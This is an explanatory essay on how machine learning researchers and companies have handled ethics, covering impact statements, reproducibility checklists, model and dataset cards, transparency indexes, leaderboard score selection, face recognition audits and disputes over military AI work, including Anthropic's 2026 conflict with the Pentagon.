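Defenders of impact statements can argue that the statements were worthwhile even if research methods stayed the same. Prunkl and colleagues hoped that writing them regularly would eventually lead researchers to consider society when choosing projects. They also thought the statements could warn policymakers of problems early and show where researchers agreed about risks. Studies of the next version of a paper would miss all of these benefits.

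There is some evidence for this view. Nanayakkara and colleagues note that an earlier study found that influential machine learning papers hardly ever discussed harm to society. Many of the 2020 statements did. In the survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, some supporters of the requirement said that thinking about the question was the most valuable part, and 16% of respondents had asked for outside help. The long statement in the GPT-3 paper covered misuse, fairness and energy use, and several of the paper's authors had worked mainly on such questions. NeurIPS gave the paper an award, so a frank discussion of harms evidently didn't prevent it from succeeding.

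But nobody seems to have measured whether discussing harms made authors more aware of them or affected their later choices. The drop in 2021 is a bad sign, since people who had formed a habit of discussing harms should have continued when the rule was relaxed. Liu and colleagues also warn that the exercise could backfire. An author who keeps writing that harm depends on other people's choices may come to believe it more firmly.

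The requirement may have had more effect through the institutions that copied it. Luccioni, Raji and the other ethics chairs of NeurIPS 2022 wrote that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford had started their own ethics reviews and cited the conference's process as an impetus. These reviews can begin before the research does. Nishi and colleagues want conferences to act earlier too, by requiring an ethics submission before the full paper. They also want authors who resubmit a paper to disclose earlier ethics flags confidentially and report whether they changed the research or disputed the concern. These reports would provide much of the information missing from their own study.

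## Are the field's reporting standards followed?

The field's reporting standards cover facts that authors should already have, such as how they ran an experiment, where their data came from and what their model does badly. Researchers have followed these standards best where the facts help other people use their work. In 2019 about three quarters of NeurIPS papers came with code, up from under half the year before. But in 2022 only about one in six model cards on Hugging Face discussed the model's limitations, and in 2025 none of 13 leading companies adequately reported how much their test questions overlapped with their training data.

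### Why researchers wanted standards

A result is reproducible if another team gets similar results using the same data and tools. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre et al., 2020) describes many ways in which papers fell short of this, even though reproducing results should be easier in machine learning than in biology, because the whole experiment happens on a computer. It cites an attempt to replicate the results of 255 papers, which succeeded for 63.5%. The success rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they didn't reply. This gap suggests that many papers had left out something a reader needed, though part of it may exist because authors who knew their results were sound were more willing to help.

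Researchers often reported too little about tuning. Before training a model, they choose settings such as how quickly it learns, and they usually try many combinations. Suppose a team tries 500 combinations for its own method and 5 for an older one. The new method may score higher only because of the extra tries, and readers can't tell unless the paper reports both numbers. Pineau and colleagues point to studies in which new methods often did no better than older ones after a more thorough search of the settings.

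Test data can also leak into training. A test should measure how well a model handles new questions, but a model that saw the questions in training may score well from memory. Models trained on large parts of the web are especially likely to have seen them.

Developers also released models without reporting their failures. A hospital that downloads a model for reading X-rays might learn only through its own mistakes that the model does badly on images of children.

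### Code and a checklist at NeurIPS

NeurIPS responded in 2019 with a programme that Pineau and colleagues helped to run. Authors had to fill in a checklist when they submitted a paper, and again with the final version if the conference accepted it. The checklist covered the range of settings they tried, how they split their data between training and testing, and whether their results had error bars, which show how much a score might vary by chance.

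NeurIPS expected, but did not require, accepted papers to come with code if they presented experiments with a new algorithm. The conference also invited volunteers to try to reproduce accepted papers. People from 73 institutions took on 173 papers, some as a course project.

| Conference | Policy on code | Papers with code at submission | Accepted papers with code in the final version |
|---|---|---|---|
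| NeurIPS 2018 | Authors may submit it | Not reported | Under 50% |
| ICML 2019 | Encouraged, and considered in decisions | 36% | 67% |
| NeurIPS 2019 | Expected with accepted papers, but not required | 40% | 74.4% |

The NeurIPS policy probably caused only part of the rise, since ICML had already reached 67% earlier that year. Some company researchers had objected that their software was proprietary, but many industry authors who left their code out at first supplied it with the final version.

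Reviewers reported that authors had provided code in 5,298 cases. They said they had looked at it in 2,255 of these and found it useful in 1,315. In another 3,881 cases, they wished that the authors had provided code.

The checklist is harder to judge, because nobody verified most of the answers. Researchers said they had clearly described their method in 97% of submissions. In 36%, they said error bars did not apply to their results, although only 9% of submissions were mainly theoretical. Many experimental papers therefore probably lacked error bars that they should have had. When researchers said they had included code, reviewers could confirm it for only 71.5% of papers, though some reviewers may have overlooked a link.

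About a third of reviewers said the checklist answers helped them evaluate a paper. Papers with more "yes" answers often did better in review, but this may be because careful authors write better papers. Pineau and colleagues said they had no conclusive evidence that the programme had improved the quality of research.

NeurIPS made this checklist part of the broader one it introduced in 2021, in which Beygelzimer and colleagues still asked authors whether they had included the code, data and instructions needed to reproduce their main results. Authors could answer "no", as they could to the question about societal impact, so NeurIPS requires an answer but not the code.

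### Datasheets

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset come with a document modelled on the datasheets used in electronics, which describe each component's operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) lists some of the questions a dataset's creators would answer: why they made it, who paid for it, and whether it is complete or a sample of a larger set. If the dataset describes people, the creators would also say whether they got the information from those people or from someone else.

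Such a document could have changed how researchers saw MS-Celeb-1M, because Microsoft would have had to state that it had not asked the people in the photographs for consent. Some researchers might have used the dataset anyway, but they could not have claimed to be unaware of the lack of consent.

Gebru and colleagues could not make anyone write a datasheet. Conferences that publish dataset papers and sites that host the files are best placed to require one. Hugging Face provides a template for a shorter document called a dataset card, but has let people upload datasets without completing it.

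*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024), the fullest count of dataset cards, covered all 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023. About 58% had a card file, but nearly half of these files were empty, so 30.9% of datasets had any documentation in a card. Those datasets accounted for 95% of downloads.

Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86% had something in all five main sections of the template. But the section on social impact, bias and other limitations made up only 2.1% of the text, while descriptions of the data and its structure took up about 70%.

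### Model cards

Mitchell and colleagues proposed a similar document for models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) lists the nine sections of a model card, which include the model's intended use, the data used to test it, ethical considerations and caveats.

Mitchell and colleagues also wanted developers to report results separately for different groups of people, because an average can hide a serious failure. Suppose a face recognition program correctly identifies 99% of light-skinned people and 80% of dark-skinned people. If 90% of the test pictures show light-skinned people, its overall accuracy is about 97%.

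In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues counted the model cards on Hugging Face in October 2022. Of 74,970 models, 32,111 had a card, or about 43%. As with datasets, the documented models accounted for most downloads (90.5%). The researchers then searched each card for words that indicated what it covered.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
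|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Only about 7% of all models on the site, including those with no card, had a limitations section. The keyword search may have missed some warnings that developers put under other headings. But the share of cards with a limitations section was also falling, even as the share with a training section rose.

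Developers may leave out limitations partly because the section is hard to write. Hugging Face's own research with users found that limitations and uses were the most difficult sections. Software can help with other parts of the card. Tools that estimated a model's carbon emissions filled in about 85% of the environmental impact sections automatically, but software can't so easily work out who might misuse a model.

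Liang and colleagues also tested whether better cards made models more popular. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote cards for 42 popular models that had no card or a very short one, spending about 40 minutes on each. The team compared these models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with those of 92 similar models.

Downloads rose by 29% for one batch of 16 models, while the comparison group showed no significant change. Downloads for the other batch, of 26 models, rose by 2.2%, about as much as in the comparison group. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch, but the trial was too small to be conclusive.

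A rise in downloads would give developers a selfish reason to write model cards, but it would not show that the cards prevented harm. A good limitations section should sometimes persuade people not to download a model, so a better trial would measure whether users chose more suitable models or avoided known failures.

These counts date from when Hugging Face was much smaller. The share of models with useful cards may have risen since then because tools now fill in more of them, or fallen because many more people upload models.

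### What large companies disclose

A more recent measure, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers a small number of powerful companies that build large general-purpose models. This third edition of the index scores each company on 100 yes-or-no questions about what it makes public, covering training data, computing power, tests, safeguards and how people use its models.

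| Year | Companies | Source of the information | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | The index team searched public sources | 37 |
| 2024 | 14 | Companies wrote reports for the team | 58 |
| 2025 | 13 | Seven companies wrote reports and the team wrote six | 40.7 |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from the new method. Companies could use their reports to publish facts they had not published before, and on average each did so for 16.6 of the questions. Readers gained from this, but a company that discloses a fact because a researcher asks for it might still not publish it routinely.

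The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because nobody can say how the 2025 models would have scored on the old questions. The team kept nine questions unchanged, reworked 36 and added 55. Some of the reworked questions became harder. For example, a company could once score a point by saying that its model could generate text, but now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. Others became easier, such as one that now covered only the five largest sources of data instead of all of them.

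The team also scored a different group of companies in 2025. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven got lower scores the second time. AI21 Labs' score fell slightly. The average for the other eight fell from about 53 to 47, a much smaller drop than in the overall average. IBM and Writer, which mainly sell to businesses, improved sharply, and IBM reached 95. The average for the other six of those eight fell from 50.5 to 35.

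The headline of Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* is fair for most of the familiar companies, though the article warns that the criteria changed. New questions can't explain some specific losses. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data.

Companies have also become less willing to take part. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies the team contacted wrote reports, compared with 7 of 23 in 2025. One company that declined said its staff were too busy. This matters for the scores because reports that the team wrote scored about half as high as companies' own. Companies that decline may be more secretive anyway, but they also lose points for facts that outsiders can't find.

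The pattern of answers resembles the one on Hugging Face. When they released their models, 12 of the 13 companies published tests of what the models could do, but only four published tests of risk. Wan and colleagues suggest that good test results help sell a model, whereas a list of risks could help someone sue the company. They also think IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs score well partly because business customers take on some of a model's risks and want to know about them.

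No company adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and its tests, so the published scores are hard to trust. If a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly but 40 of the 100 were in its training data, a reader needs its score on the other 60. When the training data is private, usually only the company can calculate that score.

An EU law now requires companies to publish a summary of their training data, with penalties from August 2026. Wan and colleagues expect this to raise scores in later editions.

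### The late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025. It called the model a preview and said it led common tests "by meaningful margins". It did not publish a model card, although Google researchers had helped to invent the format. In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) found that the card was still missing on 9 April, a week after the company had told them it was "forthcoming". Google said it had tested the model before release.

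Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after the model's release. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, reported that Kevin Bankston, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, called the card "meager". Bankston pointed out that it lacked important safety results, such as whether the model could be tricked into giving instructions for biological weapons. He thought Google might not have finished its tests, or might have decided to hold back the results until the final release.

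Google's position was closer to the second explanation. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series became generally available. According to Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (2025), a longer report appeared in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter saying that the delay broke a promise to governments. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

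This dispute is partly about when a model counts as released. The lawmakers wanted Google to count from the day the public could first use it. That definition is more useful because people who tried the preview in March could run into the same failures as later users. Google's definition would let a company postpone the full report for as long as it called the model a preview.

Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because, it said, its other models were more advanced. Each company decided which models needed a report and when to publish it, and no outside body could delay a release until the report was ready.

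### Choosing the best score

Companies can also mislead people by selecting which results to publish. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where anyone can enter a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) studied about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers, and found that the site let some companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

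Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if the versions are equally good, because every score depends partly on luck. Suppose 27 versions all have a true score of 1,300, and each measured score has a 95% margin of error of ±20 points. The highest measured score will be about 1,320 on average. This is another case of unreported tuning, since readers see the winning score but not the number of attempts.

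LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of the study in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It estimated the advantage from private tests at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would shrink to nothing as people kept voting. New votes do remove the effect of earlier luck, but a company gets much of its publicity in the first days after a release, so even a temporary advantage could be valuable.

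LMArena also denied favoring large companies. It said that its policy on private tests had been public since March 2024, and that any company could test as many versions as the system could handle. It had helped Cohere, a smaller AI company, test nine models in early 2025. Several of the study's researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this in the paper and say that their interest began when one of their own models seemed to appear too rarely.

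The two sides also disagree about whether data from the site helps companies train for its leaderboard. Singh and colleagues trained models on different amounts of this data. The model given the most won 49.9% of its contests on ArenaHard, a related test, compared with 23.5% for the model given none. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not apply to votes by people. The objection is reasonable, but it does not settle how much the data would help on the real leaderboard.

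The programmer Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first short reply had ignored the main point, that companies could test dozens of versions and hide the worse scores. LMArena addressed this in a longer reply, where it promised to label a released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes, if the company had tested more than ten versions at once. It did not agree to publish every private score, the first change Singh and colleagues had asked for.

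### Does the threat of rejection help?

Conferences have been better than Hugging Face at getting people to fill in forms. NeurIPS required authors to complete its checklist to submit a paper, whereas more than half of the models on Hugging Face had no card. This comparison is a little unfair, because anyone can upload a model, even just to try out the site. The most downloaded models are a better match for conference papers, but only 39% of their cards had a limitations section.

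The threat of rejection seems to have made less difference for code. ICML said in 2019 that it would consider whether code was available when choosing papers. NeurIPS asked for code only with the final version, after accepting a paper, yet a larger share of its papers ended up with code. The conferences differ in other ways, and NeurIPS took place later in the year. But most authors clearly didn't need a threat. They benefit when other people use their code, build on it and cite the paper.

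Pressure to report something probably matters more when authors would rather leave it out. Far fewer NeurIPS authors discussed harm to society once the conference stopped requiring a separate section. Limitations, risk tests and overlap between training and test data are also awkward to disclose, and they are the items developers most often omit when nobody can require them. A gatekeeper could therefore do the most good by requiring these items. But conferences can require them only in papers, and a company can release a model without submitting a paper.

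A required checklist answer can also be false. Pineau and colleagues listed the accuracy of these answers among the questions they had not resolved. A conference could get a good estimate by choosing 200 accepted papers at random and checking whether the code runs and uses the reported settings.

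## Did researchers give up work on surveillance, face analysis and weapons?

A researcher can fill in a model card and still build the same model, but some critics wanted researchers to stop certain kinds of work altogether, such as recognising faces for the police, predicting crime from photographs and building AI for weapons. A few researchers did stop, and several companies promised to. But other suppliers usually continued the work, and Google and OpenAI have since dropped the pledges that limited their military business.

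### The Gender Shades audit

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The usual test sets consisted mostly of light-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru built a new one from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on a six-point scale, and the three darkest types counted as "darker". The table gives the percentage of people in each group whose sex each program got wrong. The last column comes from a second audit.

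| Company | Lighter men, 2017 | Lighter women, 2017 | Darker men, 2017 | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 0.8 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 34.5 | 4.1 |
| IBM | 0.3 | 7.1 | 12.0 | 34.7 | 17.0 |
| Amazon | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 22.5 |

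Microsoft's program was right about 93.7% of all the portraits but wrong about one darker-skinned woman in five. The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the errors. So Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose parliament had good pictures of people with a wide range of skin types. All of the Microsoft program's mistakes on those pictures were about darker-skinned women.

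In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, did about as badly on this group as those three companies had in 2017.

This is some of the best evidence that public criticism can change a product quickly. But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so we can't tell how much those two had improved. The named companies also knew which test they had failed and may have tuned their programs to it.

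Amazon objected that guessing someone's sex is a different task from matching a face to a name, which is how police use the technology. Buolamwini and Gebru had called for research on whether the gaps appeared in other tasks. In December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published tests of 189 face-matching programs. Many produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Black and Asian faces than for white ones.

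### Why better accuracy did not end the argument

Accuracy matters to people who are misidentified by face recognition. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after a program wrongly matched his driving licence photo to video of a shoplifter.

Greater accuracy doesn't help people who don't want to be identified. If the police put a camera outside a mosque that 1,000 people visit on a Friday, a program that recognises 65% of the visitors gives the police 650 names. Improving the program to recognise 99% gives them 990, which makes things worse for 340 people.

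Equal error rates across racial groups would not make police use of face recognition equal. Buolamwini and Gebru cite an investigation of 100 US police departments, which found that officers were more likely to stop African Americans and to run face recognition searches on them. They add that accountability should include consent and ways to remedy harm, but their paper addresses neither.

Companies that try to make face analysis software fairer may also collect more faces. In January 2019, IBM released Diversity in Faces, a dataset of about a million pictures from Flickr, to help developers reduce bias. NBC News soon reported that the people in the pictures had not agreed to this use. The same complaint led to the withdrawal of other face datasets that year.

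### Three companies leave the US police market

By 2020 Amazon had refused for two years to stop selling its face recognition service, Rekognition, to the police, despite requests from employees, shareholders, civil rights groups and dozens of AI researchers, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio. In May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd. Within three weeks, during the protests that followed, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft changed their policies on face recognition.

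| Company | Promise in June 2020 | Later steps |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Stops offering general-purpose face recognition and analysis | Wins a British government contract in 2023 for a biometrics system that includes face matching |
| Amazon | Suspends police use of Rekognition's face matching for a year | Extends the suspension indefinitely in 2021 |
| Microsoft | Will not sell face recognition to US police departments until a national law regulates it | Starts retiring tools that guess emotion, sex and age in 2022, and in 2024 bars US police from using its Azure OpenAI service for face recognition |

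By the end of 2025, none of the three companies had announced a return to selling face recognition to US police, so their promises have lasted longer than the protests. Microsoft went further than it had promised and withdrew the kind of tool that Buolamwini and Gebru had tested.

But the promises were narrow. IBM said its British contract was consistent with its policy because the system was neither general-purpose nor for mass surveillance. Amazon's suspension covers police departments that compare faces in criminal investigations, with an exception for finding missing people. In early 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition, and Amazon said this did not break its pledge.

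The companies also gave up little. Microsoft said in 2020 that it was not selling face recognition to US police departments, although emails obtained by the American Civil Liberties Union showed that it had tried to sell the technology to the federal Drug Enforcement Administration. Amazon had few known police customers. Police could still buy from other suppliers, including Clearview AI, which had collected billions of photographs from the web. The program that misidentified Williams used technology from NEC and Rank One, so the three withdrawals would not have prevented his arrest.

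Researchers provided the evidence that these products made more mistakes on darker-skinned people. But Amazon had known about that evidence since at least January 2019 and kept selling them. It gave way only after police racism had become a national political issue, which researchers did not control.

### The paper that claimed to recognise criminals

In May 2020 Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania announced software that could supposedly predict from one photograph of a face whether someone was likely to be a criminal. The university claimed 80% accuracy and no racial bias, and said the publisher Springer Nature would print a paper on the software in a book series.

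More than 2,000 people, many of them researchers, eventually signed an open letter asking Springer Nature to drop the paper and all publishers to refuse similar work. Their main objection was to the labels. Training a program to identify criminals by their faces requires faces labelled "criminal", and those labels record whom the police arrested and the courts convicted. If police arrest Black people more often for the same behaviour, the program learns that pattern, and a high accuracy score shows only that it reproduces the pattern well.

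A 2016 paper by Wu and Zhang was a precedent. Buolamwini and Gebru mention it among work that purports to infer a person's propensity towards crime from their face. In the paper's printed examples, the non-criminals seemed to be smiling faintly and the criminals did not, so critics suspected that the program had learnt to detect smiles.

Springer Nature replied that its editor had rejected the Harrisburg paper on 16 June after peer review, about a week before the letter came out. If so, the letter can't have caused the rejection, although criticism on social media in May may have influenced it. The university had deleted its announcement by then.

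The reviewers' decision was not inevitable, because another Springer Nature journal, the *Journal of Big Data*, had published a similar paper that January that claimed 97% accuracy. Its authors retracted it in the summer of 2020, saying they had not obtained approval from an ethics committee, so the retraction did not establish that the idea was unsound.

Researchers have continued to publish papers on inferring character from faces. In January 2021 Michal Kosinski reported in *Scientific Reports*, also from Springer Nature, that a program could guess with about 72% accuracy whether people were liberal or conservative from their photographs. He presented the result as a warning about privacy. In 2025 American economists released a working paper in which they estimated the personalities of 96,000 business school graduates from their photographs and related the estimates to their careers. Although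 these papers don't predict crime, employers or governments could use their methods to judge individuals by their faces in much the same way. Nobody seems to have counted the papers that still predict criminality.

Signatories did have some power, since Springer Nature depends on researchers to write and review for it. That power works against a single notorious paper but is harder to use against hundreds of obscure ones published without a press release. Since February 2025, the EU has gone further by prohibiting the use of AI to predict that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits, but the law exempts systems built only for research, so it doesn't stop anyone from publishing.

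### From vision papers to surveillance patents

The Harrisburg paper was easy to criticize because its purpose was plain. Most computer vision papers describe a general technique, such as tracking an object through a video, and other people decide how to use it.

*The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023) analysed three decades of computer vision papers and the patents that cited them, more than 40,000 documents in all. *Nature* published a later version in 2025. The number of papers cited in surveillance patents rose more than fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s, and the researchers linked the field's papers to more than 11,000 such patents.

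Kalluri and colleagues found that the vision research cited in surveillance patents came from many institutions rather than just a few. For most universities, companies and countries whose vision papers were cited in patents, surveillance patents cited the majority of those papers. Elite universities and big technology companies were among the largest sources of these papers. Researchers also often avoided mentioning people. A paper might describe tracking "objects" when the objects in its pictures were pedestrians.

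The fivefold rise is less striking because the whole field grew enormously over the same period. The finding that most patented vision research has surveillance uses is more informative, but it depends on what counts as surveillance. A patented method for detecting pedestrians could help a car brake or help the police follow a crowd. Companies also draft patents to cover as many uses as possible, and never build many of the things they describe. Nor does a patent's citation of a paper prove that the inventors needed it. The study is therefore good evidence of how common surveillance uses are in the field, but weaker evidence of how many working surveillance systems the research made possible.

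It also can't tell us whether the protests of 2020 changed anything, since it covers the decades before them.

One prominent researcher, Joseph Redmon, did give up. He had created YOLO, a fast and popular program for finding objects in pictures. In February 2020 he announced that he had stopped doing computer vision research because he could no longer ignore its military uses and the risks to privacy. Within a few months other developers had published two new versions of YOLO, and the series has continued since. Redmon gave up a successful line of work, but his departure couldn't slow anyone else down because the code was public.

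### A five-day boycott in South Korea

Researchers had a quicker success with weapons. In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean technical university, opened a centre for military AI with Hanwha Systems, part of a group that made cluster bombs. In early April more than 50 AI researchers from around the world, led by Toby Walsh in Sydney, announced a boycott. They said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join its projects until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control.

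KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, gave that assurance almost at once, and Walsh and colleagues called off the boycott after five days.

The signatories had leverage, because KAIST wanted to be an international university and they could refuse to work with it without losing much themselves. They also asked for very little. Shin said the university had never intended to build such weapons, and the centre stayed open. It planned to work on command systems, navigation for unmanned submarines, and tracking and recognising objects, any of which could become part of a weapon. There seems to be no public check on whether KAIST kept its word. An outsider would struggle to check, since much military research is secret and people disagree about how much human control is "meaningful".

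### Google's pledge and its removal

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out vehicles, people and other objects in drone video. When Google employees learned in early 2018 that the company was helping, about 4,000 of them signed a letter saying that Google should not be in the business of war. About a dozen resigned. More than 1,000 academics signed a letter supporting the employees.

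In June Google said it would not renew the Maven contract when it ended in 2019. A week later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles that ruled out weapons and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Internal emails suggest that Google had hoped the work might grow to $250 million a year. That was little for a company with over $130 billion in revenue, and the engineers who might have left were scarce, expensive and sought after by rivals.

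Project Maven continued with other contractors. In 2024 the Pentagon awarded the data company Palantir a $480 million contract for the system that grew out of it, and in 2025 raised the contract's limit to about $1.3 billion. The protest got Google out of the project, but it had little visible effect on whether the US military used AI to find targets.

Google also stayed in the defence business. Pichai had said from the start that the company would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training. In 2022 Google won a share of a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion. In 2024 staff occupied offices to protest against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and Google fired about 50 people. Technology companies had by then laid off many workers, so employees who objected could no longer assume they would be hard to replace.

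On 4 February 2025 Google removed its list of AI uses it had pledged not to pursue, including weapons and surveillance. The pledge had lasted six years and eight months. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the change in a post, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. In 2018 Hassabis and thousands of other researchers had signed a separate pledge not to take part in developing lethal autonomous weapons. The 2025 post announced no such weapon, so it does not contradict his personal pledge, but Google no longer has a published rule against making one.

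OpenAI changed its rules with much less fuss. Its usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted those words but kept a general ban on using its services to harm people or develop weapons. OpenAI said it wanted to allow projects such as cybersecurity work with the Pentagon's research agency. By the end of that year it was working with the defence company Anduril on systems to stop hostile drones. Neither company faced any penalty for abandoning its rule, because each had written its own rule and was free to change it.

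### The case for working with the military

Defenders of military work deny that giving it up would be a correction. Their first argument is that elected governments answer to voters for how they fight, whereas a company's engineers answer to nobody outside the company. Jeff Bezos of Amazon said in 2018 that the United States would be in trouble if its big technology companies turned their backs on the Defense Department.

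They also argue that refusal doesn't stop the technology. In their view, China's army will use AI whatever Google's staff think, so if the best American engineers stay away, the US military will have worse systems. General Joseph Dunford, then the highest-ranking US officer, complained in 2019 that Google would not work with the Pentagon even though its research in China indirectly helped the Chinese military. Project Maven's later history supports the claim that other suppliers will take on work that one company refuses.

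Better recognition software may also save civilians, if it helps an analyst notice a school bus next to a target. Whether it does depends on how commanders use it. If software halves the number of civilians killed by mistake per strike but lets an army carry out three times as many strikes, the army will kill 50% more civilians by mistake.

In reply to the first argument, the protesters can say that employees in a democracy may decline work they find wrong. Accepting that soldiers should follow an elected government doesn't oblige every programmer to help them. The first argument is stronger against a company that sells to the military and then wants to control how the military uses the product. A dispute in 2026 was mainly about this kind of control.

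### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had accepted military work. US defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

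In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control. He also thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not protect people enough.

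On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he threatened to use emergency powers to compel it to provide Claude without the limits, or to declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on the military. Anthropic refused. On the 27th President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and the Pentagon moved to exclude it from defence contracts. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said its terms also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had rejected.

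The Pentagon's supporters say that an army can't make plans that depend on a supplier that may object to a lawful operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses of something the military depends on. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied in February 2026 that the department wanted to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or to use autonomous weapons without human involvement. If that is true, the two limits would have done little to restrict the Pentagon, and the dispute was mainly about who had the right to set them.

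Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limits. The district court found that they were purely contractual and that the company could not directly see how the military used Claude. A breach would probably have become known only through a leak or an official inquiry.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the district court in San Francisco ruled for the company, finding that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model of its kind. But on 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the other law. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), that ruling leaves in place restrictions on the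 military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) predicts in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the government in three major cases since 2018.

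This refusal has been the most expensive of those described here. Anthropic told the court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, but it kept both limits. Its leverage was the quality of its product. Hegseth told its executives that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", and the government kept discussing how it might use a newer Anthropic model while fighting the company in court. But Hegseth also told them that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.

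Researchers elsewhere could do little to change that. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic, but their companies continued to supply the Pentagon. Even if Anthropic won completely in court, the two limits would not return to a military contract, because Lin's ruling leaves the Pentagon free to buy AI from someone else.

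## Which changes to the profession's own rules and customs lasted?

Researchers run their own conferences and journals, and three changes they made there have lasted: they renamed a conference, retired a test photograph taken from *Playboy*, and let authors change their names on old papers. Conferences have had much less success stopping reviewers from having language models do their work. In an anonymous 2026 survey, more than a fifth of the ICML reviewers under a complete ban admitted breaking it.

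### NIPS becomes NeurIPS

For about 30 years, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems used the acronym NIPS. The word is slang for nipples and, as *NIPS Name Debate* points out, an old slur against people of Japanese origin. The petition *#ProtestNIPS* gives examples of the jokes that followed, including a pre-conference event called "TITS" and T-shirts with the slogan "my NIPS are NP-hard".

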